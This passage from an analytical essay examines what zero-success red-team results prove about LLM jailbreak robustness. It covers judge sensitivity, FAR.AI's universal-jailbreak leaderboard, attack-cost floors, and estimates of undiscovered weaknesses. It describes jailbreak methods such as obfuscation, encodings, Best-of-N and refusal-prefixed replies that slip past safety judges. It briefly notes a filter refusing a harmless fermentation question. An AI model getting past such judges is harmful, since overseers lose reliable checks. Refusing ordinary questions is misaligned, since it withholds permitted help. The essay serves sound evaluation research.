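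Suppose a model fails on 10% of attacks that use obfuscation and 1% of the rest. Its overall ASR is about 1.5% in the benchmark mix, where 5% of attacks use obfuscation, and about 7.2% in the competition mix, where 69% do. The model is equally secure in both cases, so the difference comes only from the mix of attacks.

Reweighting doesn't make up for having few draws from a group. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent draws in the benchmark proportions, 50 with obfuscation and 950 without, and every attack fails. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.3% for the benchmark mix. For the competition mix it is about 4%, because only 50 draws tested the group that now makes up 69% of attacks. A tester who plans for the competition mix can avoid this problem with stratified sampling. If 690 draws with obfuscation and 310 without all failed, the limit for that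 mix would again be about 0.3%.

Testers can use the same approach to correct for people's habits and for the concentration of automated search. They can assign attack families to red-teamers, or have a search program make a fixed number of attempts with each technique, as in a taxonomy sweep like AutoPI's. They still have to justify the weights, because weights based on the benchmarks, the competition and the real incidents would differ.

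No weight can correct for a group with no attacks in the sample. Scenario framing appears in 4% of the LLMail-Inject sample and in none of AgentDojo's templates. If a model passes a test that omits scenario framing, its success rate on the competition's mix of attacks could be 4 percentage points higher than the test's estimate, because every scenario-framing attack might work. The tester has to add scenario-framing attacks before the results can support a tighter limit.

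Reweighting also fails if the tested attacks are not representative of their class. If a developer has trained a model on the published examples of all six classes, the measured success rates may be too low in every class, and then no choice of weights will correct the overall rate. The tester then needs newly written attacks in each class, or private ones that the developer has not seen. Reweighting cannot account for a technique that no one on the test team knows about, because the tester has no success rate or weight for it.

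## How often does scoring miss a successful attack?

A sampled attack can work on the model and still be recorded as a failure if the judge scores the harmful reply as harmless.

A judge can flag a harmless reply as a successful attack (a false positive) or miss a successful attack (a false negative). Its sensitivity, s, is the share of successful attacks that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

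When few attacks succeed, most flags can be wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes keyword-matching judges that flag about 90% of true successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a judge flags 45 of them and 285 harmless replies, so about six in seven flags are false. A tester can find the false flags by reading the 330 flagged replies, but the five missed successes are among the 670 unflagged replies, which nobody has a reason to read.

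A single missed success makes a report of zero successes wrong, whereas a developer whose test reports 300 successes still learns that the model is weak, even if the judge missed 50 more. Any scoring error in a run with no flags is a false negative, because a false positive would have been a flag.

### The same replies, scored by different judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much garak's results depend on its judges. They ran 25 attack categories against three models, collected about 23,000 replies and scored each one twice. The first score came from garak's own detectors, most of which match words or patterns. The second came from a language model, Grok-4.1, given a general description of what counts as success. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the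 "continuation" category to 97% in "misleading".

To estimate which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, score the replies in those 22 categories. Grok agreed with it 89% of the time and garak's detectors 72%. The gap was widest in a few categories, such as malware generation (95% and 21%). The detectors did better than Grok in four categories. Neither judge matched GPT-5.2 on more than 74% of replies in the categories for encoded text, controversial topics and cross-site scripting (malicious code placed in a web page). GPT-5.2 makes mistakes too, though it agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200.

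Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge could raise or lower a category's attack success rate by up to 33 percentage points. That is a worst case, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Their accuracy figures combine false positives and false negatives, so they don't show how many successful attacks a judge misses.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reports the two errors separately. The test used 596 replies to HarmBench requests, each labelled by three people. By majority vote, 270 of the replies (45%) were harmful. Gao compared a classifier trained for this task with three small general-purpose models that had instructions to act as judges. The counts behind the published figures give these results:

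| Judge | Sensitivity | Harmless replies flagged | ASR the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The last two judges rarely raise a false alarm, so a tester who checked only what they flagged would think they were reliable. Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions, and larger models may do much better.

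A reply that starts with a refusal is especially likely to mislead a judge. Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful replies that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The general-purpose models then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. A target model produces the same kind of reply when it apologises and then answers anyway.

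Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 of the replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. StrongREJECT had already flagged all of these replies, so they were harder to score than ordinary output.

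The errors favoured some attacks over others. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported attack success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision. Each extra reply gives the judge another chance to wrongly rate a reply as harmful. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

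Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT scored as harmless, so the study can't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed, which is the number a tester needs to interpret a passed test.

### Correcting the limit

Suppose a share p of the attacks in a library succeed, and the judge finds a share s of those successes. A random draw then produces a correct flag with probability p × s. To find the upper limit on p after n draws with no flags, the tester solves

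(1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives

p ≈ 3/(n × s).

This limit is the rule-of-three limit divided by the judge's sensitivity. Timm and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.764 for FAR.AI's judge, which raises the limit for 1,000 draws from 0.30% to 0.39%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the limit would be 1.7%, and with Qwen2.5-3B about 5%.

The formula ignores false positives, so its limit is slightly too high, which errs on the safe side. The false-positive rate can still help check the judge. A judge that flags 1% of harmless replies should raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 replies, and the chance of it raising none is about 1 in 23,000. If the raw results contain no flags, the judge is probably behaving differently on this model than it did in validation, and its sensitivity may have changed too.

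Corrections designed for ordinary success rates don't help with a pass. Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, but zero multiplied by anything is still zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula that also uses specificity, the share of harmless replies that the judge correctly leaves unflagged:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

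If the reported success rate is 0 and specificity is 1, the corrected estimate is 0 whether the judge finds 95% of successes or 5%. If specificity is 0.99, the corrected estimate is usually negative. The tester therefore needs an upper limit on the true success rate instead.

The sensitivity figure is uncertain. A judge that finds all 20 successes in a validation set could still have a true sensitivity as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Using 0.86 in the formula raises the limit for 1,000 draws to 0.35%. Two 95% limits used together guarantee only 90% confidence, so a careful tester would calculate each at a higher confidence level.

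### When the judge is blind to a whole family

The corrected limit assumes that s applies to the successes that could occur in this test. It may not, because s is an average, and a judge may find nearly every success from one attack family and none from another.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 draws make the model reply in a code that the judge can't read. If all 100 succeed, the judge still records no successes, although the true success rate is at least 10%, about 25 times the corrected limit. The judge's average sensitivity doesn't reveal this problem. If this family of attacks accounts for one in ten successes in the validation set, and the judge finds 85% of the others, its overall sensitivity is 76.5%, almost the same as in the example above.

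*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a case from outside red-teaming. The automatic quality gate for a food and drink ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read them found 23 distinct defects. The language model behind the gate had detected many problems of this kind, and in a set of 220 conversations it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the gate didn't use those notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Testing more conversations would not have helped, because the gate's sensitivity to most of these defects was zero.

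A tester can measure the judge's sensitivity and calculate a limit separately for each attack family. If the validation set contains no successful attacks from a family, the tester can't use the judge's results to calculate a limit for it.

### Does sensitivity carry over to a robust model?

Measuring sensitivity requires successful attacks, and a robust model produces few or none, so testers tend to measure it on models that are easier to break. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's error rates on another model assumes that the judge behaves the same way on both models.

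*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against that assumption. It compared two common judges on 5.27 million replies. The gap between the judges varied with the target, reaching 24% for some models and 25% for some attacks. It varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

A diagnostic test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity where the disease is rare (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). Red-team scoring could similarly miss a larger share of successful attacks on robust models, where such attacks are rare. A weak model may answer a harmful request in full, which is easy to recognise, while a successful attack on a robust model may produce only a partial, hedged or disguised answer.

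The target's own safeguards can also remove the successes that are easiest to detect. Suppose a developer filters replies with a program that catches 90% of harmful ones, and a tester uses the same program as the judge. The judge would detect 90% of harmful replies from the unfiltered model. But every harmful reply from the filtered model has already got past that program, so the judge will miss them all if it classifies a given reply the same way each time. A judge that is only similar to the filter would miss fewer, but it could still detect well below 90%.

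### One reply can miss a working attack

If an attack works one time in ten, a test that samples one reply misses it 90% of the time, even with a perfect judge. The tester needs 29 replies to bring that below 5%, or 38 replies if the judge's sensitivity is 0.764 and its errors on different replies are independent. More replies won't help if the judge can't read their format.

Many testers set the temperature to 0 to make replies more consistent, but a model can still refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models switched between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. Tests with a single reply per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt, but if an attack works one time in ten, three replies would still miss it 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability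 Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 replies to each prompt at each temperature and found that about 5.5% of replies at temperature 0 were failures. Beyer and colleagues note that users usually get replies sampled at higher temperatures, so a test at 0 can make a model look safer than it is in use.

How much this matters for a random sample depends on the question. One reply to each of 1,000 random variants is enough to limit the average success rate per attempt. The limit on the share of variants that ever work is much looser. If each working variant succeeds one time in ten, and none of the 1,000 produces a flag, the limits are:

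| Replies to each variant | Limit with a perfect judge | Limit with a sensitivity of 0.764 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.73% | 0.91% |
| 30 | 0.31% | 0.33% |

However, the number of replies a tester can collect is limited. With 1,000 replies and a perfect judge, testing 1,000 variants once each gives a limit of 3.0%, while testing 200 variants five times each gives 3.6%. For a large library, it is therefore better to try new variants than to repeat old ones. Repetition is more useful when the tester wants to rule out particular attacks.

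### Reading the apparent failures

Checking only the flagged replies measures precision, not how many successes were missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal results, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal results, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. If disease is equally common among the patients in each group who had no biopsy, the scan found about 67 of 117 cases overall, or 57%. That correction depends on just five missed cases, and the paper warns that such corrections are inadequate when few missed cases are available.

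A red team can avoid this bias by having people read a random sample of the replies that the judge didn't flag. Suppose they read 100 of 1,000 and find no harmful ones. At 95% confidence, the judge may still have missed as many as 28 successful attacks among the 1,000. This limit of 2.8% is much higher than 0.39%, but it doesn't depend on a sensitivity figure from another model. If people read all 1,000 replies and make no mistakes, the original limit of 0.30% applies again.

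A small audit is more likely to reveal common scoring errors than rare ones. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. A team could also read 30 unflagged replies from each attack family. If 10% of a family's unflagged replies were harmful, the team would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Encoded replies, replies that begin with a refusal, and long conversations deserve extra attention.

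If no attack on the target succeeds, testers can mix known harmful replies, written in the target's usual style, into its output and count how many the judge finds. This measures the judge's sensitivity to the planted replies, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Neither method can detect an attack that failed when tested but would have succeeded if the tester had sent it again.

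Human readers also make mistakes. Gao had two people label 80 harmful replies that had fooled a judge after harmless text was added. They disagreed on five, all of which were still harmful. In two of the five, a refusal at the start of the reply had misled one of the readers.

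## What did FAR.AI's zero results establish?

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four commercial models and found no universal jailbreak on two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI published the results as its AI Security Leaderboard, with enough detail about sampling and scoring to work out how much can be concluded from the zero results.

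### How the test worked

Timm and colleagues divide their 67 techniques by role. Each of the 23 "core strategies" carries the harmful request and can serve as an attack on its own. The other 44 techniques modify that attack. They consist of 21 "augmentations", such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 transformations, such as an encoding, and six prewritten follow-up messages. A variant has one core strategy, any set of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. Turning the 21 augmentations on or off gives up to 2 million combinations for each core strategy, which is why the library allows more than 100 million valid variants.

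The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random, split evenly among the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer then specified another 500 by hand, with the same even split, but chose techniques that had worked well in the past and left out those that seemed unpromising.

The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions about information that is dangerous in itself, and the other half stated a harmful purpose openly. Sending every variant with every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. To save money, the researchers used a three-stage funnel, applied separately to each combination of variant, model and domain:

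| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A variant that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The next table counts the variants that were universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random variants (of 1,000) | Expert variants (of 500) | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
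|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

FAR.AI also found none on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from the same two companies.

### What the random draws rule out

This paragraph assumes that the funnel would have caught every universal jailbreak in the sample. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random draws puts the upper limit on the share of variants that are universal jailbreaks at about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that the two models are harder to break than the others. If Claude Fable 5 had been as weak as Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which 1.8% of random variants were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would have been less than one in 70 million.

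The 0.3% is the chance that the next variant drawn in the same way would be universal. If every valid variant had been equally likely to be drawn, 0.3% of 100 million would be 300,000 universal variants. But each core strategy received the same number of draws regardless of how many valid variants it had, so the count could be higher or lower.

Each core strategy had only about 43 random draws, which gives an upper limit of about 7% on the share of its variants that are universal. If one core strategy accounted for half of the 100 million variants, more than 3 million of its variants could be universal without contradicting the result.

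A random search is also likely to miss a jailbreak that needs a precise combination. Suppose a jailbreak works only with one specific core strategy, one specific transformation and three specific augmentations. If each augmentation is included half the time, and using no transformation is as likely as using any one of the 17, about one draw in 3,300 has all five parts. A thousand draws would have a 74% chance of missing it.

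### Would the funnel have caught a universal jailbreak?

A jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests, the lowest rate that counts as universal, would still fail the first screen about 3% of the time by succeeding on three or fewer of the eight requests. This assumes one reply to each request and perfect scoring.

A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judged each reply on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. To count as a success, a reply had to reach a set threshold on all three. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. If its misses were independent, the judge would record a success on only 57% of requests for the jailbreak in this example, and the jailbreak would fail the first screen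 about 22% of the time.

The third stage would be much harder to pass. A jailbreak with an expected score of 57% would reach the required 75% only about 0.1% of the time. Even one that worked on every request would have an expected score of 76.4% and pass about two times in three. If no variant got past the first screen on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the later stages made no difference, and allowing for the 22% raises the limit only from 0.3% to about 0.4%. If some variants got further, the zero result would be weak evidence against universal jailbreaks that only just meet the 75% definition.

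The results on Grok 4.5 suggest that, for strong jailbreaks, it is too pessimistic to assume that the judge misses successes independently. The judge flagged at least 75% of the replies from each of 385 expert variants. If it routinely missed almost a quarter of the successes from such variants, that result would be unlikely unless nearly all the variants worked on almost every request. The judge may mostly miss partial answers, which weaker attacks produce more often.

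However, the 23.6% is another case of verification bias, because it depends on how Timm and colleagues chose the replies to label. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they took roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. The published counts imply that 58 of the 206 unflagged replies, or 28%, were successful attacks. In a run where the judge flagged only 20% of replies, the same error rates would mean that it found fewer than half of the successful attacks.

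The evidence for robust models is more direct. The researchers drew 100 random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5. The first readers marked five of the GPT-5.5 replies as successful attacks that the judge had missed, but a blind second reading reversed all five. That left no successes among the 200 replies, which means that at most about 1.5% of such replies were harmful, at 95% confidence.

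This audit makes it less likely that the judge missed many successes on well-defended models. But both audited models are older than the two that scored zero on the leaderboard. The second reading also covered only replies on which the first reader and the judge disagreed, so it could increase agreement between the labels and the judge's verdicts but not reduce it. And a 1.5% share of harmful replies would be enough for about 2% of variants to be universal in all five domains.

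### Would an attacker really have to spend $14,200?

Timm and colleagues state, with 95% confidence, that if a universal jailbreak exists for a model with no successes, an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. They imagine an attacker who takes variants in random order and screens each on eight requests. If a variant works on at least half, the attacker tests it on up to 103 requests in total and stops at the first one confirmed as universal. The expected cost is

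price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried per success × redundancy factor.

When no variant succeeds, the third term is infinite, so the researchers replace the number of successes with the rule-of-three limit of about 3. This gives 1,000/3, or about 334 variants. Testing all 334 on 103 requests each takes about 34,400 attempts, which cost $14,200 at about 41 cents each.

An attacker who screens variants first should pay much less than one who tests every variant in full. If nearly every variant fails the screen, each takes eight attempts instead of 103, and 334 variants cost about $1,100 at the same price per attempt. Yet the published floor is $14,200 for both attackers, and it stays between $13,900 and $14,200 when the length of the screen varies from 0 to 30 attempts. The floor therefore seems to include the cost of an almost complete test of every variant, even those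 an attacker would discard after screening.

The floor is also the same for every model and domain where random search found nothing, even though models differ in price. Grok 4.5 in biology is one of these cases. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 across the other domains at an average of $58 each, so it spent about $3,650 on the random search. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost at most 9 cents. At that price, even the full test of 334 variants would cost about $3,100.

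Even with the right prices, the formula would give a lower bound on the average cost of a random search, and many attackers would pay less than the average. If exactly one variant in 334 were universal and the average cost were $14,200, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that much. A quarter would succeed within the first 96 variants, which would cost about $4,100.

The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses variants well. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's variants were universal about 26 times as often as random ones. With the same advantage on Claude Fable 5, the expected cost would fall from $14,200 to about $550. An attacker who copied someone else's working jailbreak would spend almost nothing to find it.

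The redundancy factor uses FAR.AI's effective sample size to raise the cost when the successful variants are near-copies. It can't be calculated without any successes, so the floor leaves it out. This omission doesn't make the floor too high, because the factor is never less than 1.

When some variants succeed, the factor is hard to justify for this kind of attacker. If 10 variants out of 1,000 work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes on about the 91st try on average, whether the 10 are near-copies or completely different. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block 10 near-copies with one fix.

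FAR.AI's dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, gives $24 as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the model's cheapest domain. The formula above gives $206 for the same domain, which makes it the most expensive of the four in which random search broke the model. But Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro by both methods, and the models' ranking stayed the same in every variation of the formula the researchers tried. They acknowledge that the estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools.

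### What the expert's attacks add

The expert did not choose at random, so the rule of three can't be used to turn the 500 failures into a limit for the whole library. The failures are still evidence because, as Kaur argues, a failed campaign is informative if the same procedure usually breaks a model known to be unsafe. The expert's variants were universal 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their complete failure on the other two models makes it very unlikely that those models share the same weaknesses.

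Part of the expert's advantage came from the choice of combinations. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explains that some random combinations repeat the same idea, whereas an expert can combine two different kinds of strategy. The expert's jailbreaks also worked across more domains. But all 500 came from one person, who did not adapt them to any particular model or domain. An expert who spent the same effort on Claude Fable 5 alone might do better.

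Timm and colleagues also compared where the two searches succeeded. They calculated the average attack success rate for each of the five domains on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then ranked the ten results for each search. The rankings had a correlation of 0.93. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find a different kind of vulnerability.

The correlation is good evidence that a random search can identify a vulnerable model's weakest domains. It is weaker evidence that the two searches found the same vulnerabilities, because two attacks can have similar success rates in a domain while exploiting different flaws. Both searches also used the same 67 techniques, so neither could find a weakness that only another technique would expose. The ten results don't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the correlation can't show whether an expert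 would find anything on a model where random search finds nothing.

### What the zeros leave open

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models that scored zero. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that, with enough effort, a universal jailbreak can still be found for all of these models. According to the programme's notes, this would take a determined expert weeks for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, similarly reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested.

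A model can also score zero and still give harmful answers. A variant that obtained dangerous information from three of the eight requests in every domain would fail the first screen and never appear in the results. When the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one answer to a cyberattack request that the judge scored as harmful. So the announcement's claim that the two models "held against every attack we ran" is accurate only if an attack has to be universal to count. Gleave thinks universal jailbreaks may get too much attention, since a narrow one could still reveal a key step in making a weapon.

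Each zero describes a company's whole service, including its filters. When the researchers sent the 360 requests to Claude Fable 5 without any attack, the service blocked every one before the model could reply. Broad filters can make a model harder to break, but they can also block harmless questions. Gleave recalls asking Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being passed to another model because the question counted as biology. The leaderboard doesn't measure how much usefulness a company gave up to get its zero.

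FAR.AI acknowledges most of these limits. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the zeros as "not a certificate of safety" and says that FAR.AI deliberately withheld some attacks. In its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI asks developers to protect their models against known or easily found jailbreaks of the kinds in its library. A developer fails the standard if such a jailbreak reliably gets detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI treats a failure as proof that a model's safeguards are behind the best in the industry, but it does not treat a pass as proof of security. The zeros are good evidence that the two models meet this standard, because neither 1,000 random variants nor 500 chosen by an expert produced a universal jailbreak.

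FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, and its comparison of two Grok versions shows why a new model needs a new test. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

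## Can undiscovered attacks be estimated from those already found?

When some attacks succeed, as hundreds did on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, testers can also learn from the pattern of successes about weaknesses they have not found. If the same few types of attack keep succeeding, more testing of the same kind will probably find little new, but if nearly every success is of a different type, many more types probably remain undiscovered. Ecologists reason this way about the species they have missed in a forest, and red teams can use three of their methods.

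### The chance that the next success is of a new type

Suppose a red team has collected 200 successful attacks on a model and sorted them into 30 types. Twelve types appear only once and six appear exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new type is

f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%,

where f₁ is the number of types that appear once and n is the number of successes. Statisticians call the chance itself the missing mass.

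This works by treating each success in turn as if it were the next one found. In exactly 12 of the 200 cases, the other 199 successes don't include its type, so the estimated chance of a new type is 12 in 200. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) points out that this is strictly an estimate for a sample of 199. It is therefore slightly too high on average for all 200, by at most half a percentage point in this example.

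The argument assumes that every success is an independent draw from the same population and belongs to exactly one type. The 6% is the chance that the next success, rather than the next attempt, reveals a new type. If the team needed 10,000 attempts to get its 200 successes, the chance per attempt is about 0.12%.

With 200 successes, the estimate comes with a weak guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound by the computer scientists McAllester and Ortiz, under which the error is at most

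1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

with probability 1 − γ. At 95% confidence and n = 200, that is 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 42%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 10,300 successes. The margin is so wide because it has to hold for every possible population. Lee and Böhme used a search program to look for better formulas and found some with about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, but these need independent draws too.

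Most of these guarantees also assume that the tester fixed the sample size in advance. A team that checks the figure after every batch and stops when it looks low will sometimes stop on a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the team checks. The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some value u. The gambler's money grows a little after each test that reveals nothing new and shrinks sharply after each test that does. If it reaches 20 times the starting sum, the team can reject u and all higher values at 95% confidence.

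Li and colleagues tried to estimate how likely new kinds of failure were, using about 5,000 recorded sessions with AI coding agents. A language model sorted the failures, which came from at most 1,033 sessions, into 538 categories, so many categories were rare. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of a new kind of failure.

### How many types there are

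The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns the number of types. It uses the types that appear once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

types seen + f₁² / (2f₂) = 30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42.

The formula would be right on average if all the rare types were equally common. If each one turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of types that appear zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is the number of missing types. If some rare types are much rarer than others, more of them are missing than the formula suggests. The 42 is therefore an estimate of the minimum, and it is subject to chance. The formula sets no maximum. A version corrected for small samples gives 39. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses that version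 to count undiscovered fragments of useful prompts.

A team can also estimate what more testing would achieve. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) gives a formula for the number of types the team can expect to have seen after m more draws:

types seen + f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))ᵐ],

where f₀ is the estimated number of missing types, here 12. Another 200 successes should reveal about eight new types. A companion formula predicts that the chance of a new type would then fall from 6% to about 2%. Since 12 is a minimum, more than eight new types could easily turn up.

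### Two teams and their overlap

In capture-recapture, a biologist catches, marks and releases some frogs, then catches a second batch and counts how many have marks. With red teams, the two batches are the weaknesses that two teams find separately.

Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with six in common, so 16 are known. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it found half of all weaknesses, there are 20. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives

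(12 + 1)(10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 19,

which leaves about three undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimate is fragile. If the teams had shared five weaknesses it would be 23, and if they had shared seven it would be 17.

Geer's column *The Undiscovered* (2015) proposed the method for software vulnerabilities and listed its assumptions, including that every frog is equally easy to catch and that the population doesn't change between catches. The first assumption fails for red teams because some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. Teams also read the same papers and use the same tools, so they tend to find the same weaknesses and miss the same ones. Both problems make the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 40 weaknesses, and 20 of them need a technique that neither team knows. The two teams could get exactly the same results as before, and the formula would still give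 19.

Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error, because less overlap between their findings raises the estimated total. If one team tries only encodings and the other only role-play, they might find just one weakness in common, and the estimate would jump to about 70. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar case in counting citations, where the two "catches" were citations by label and citations by name. Authors need only one of the two, so just 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up by name.

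Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly shared failures can distort an estimate. The study estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log, in an experiment where the true number was known. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages, and the 95% interval based on those two alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which misses actions for different reasons, a 95% interval contained it in 269. Readers can't detect this problem from the estimate itself. In one simulation, where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state didn't show, the share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals were hardly any wider.

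For red-teaming, this suggests choosing teams that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as human experts and a search program. Even these may overlap too much, because all the strategies of PIMiner, an automated attacker, derive from public techniques. Geer also passes on advice, from a 1993 study of design reviews at Bell Labs, to group faults by how hard they are to find and make a separate estimate for each group. This works only if more than one reviewer finds some of the faults in each group.

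VSAT, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that Theodoro cites, uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. It treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate catch, and it counts weaknesses in the application, not in the language model. If the same model audits through every lens, it will have the same blind spots each time, and the estimated total number of weaknesses will be too low. Theodoro also cites a project that used language-model judges as the catches to count labelling errors. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

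### What software testers learned

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults. It treats each input as an animal and the behaviour the input triggers, such as its path through the code, as the animal's species. A security researcher can then estimate how likely the next input is to trigger new behaviour, and judge whether another week of fuzzing is worthwhile.

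Many fuzzers don't draw inputs independently. AFL, for example, keeps inputs that reach new parts of a program and builds later inputs from them. Böhme calls the resulting distortion adaptive bias. To measure it, Böhme ran AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and compared the estimates with what happened later. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the runs went on. The estimate from one run was fairly representative of other runs of the same length.

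This is encouraging for adaptive red-teaming, but red teams have far less data. By 2018, Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day, while a red team may have only a few hundred successes. Böhme's test also compared AFL only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would hold for a different search method.

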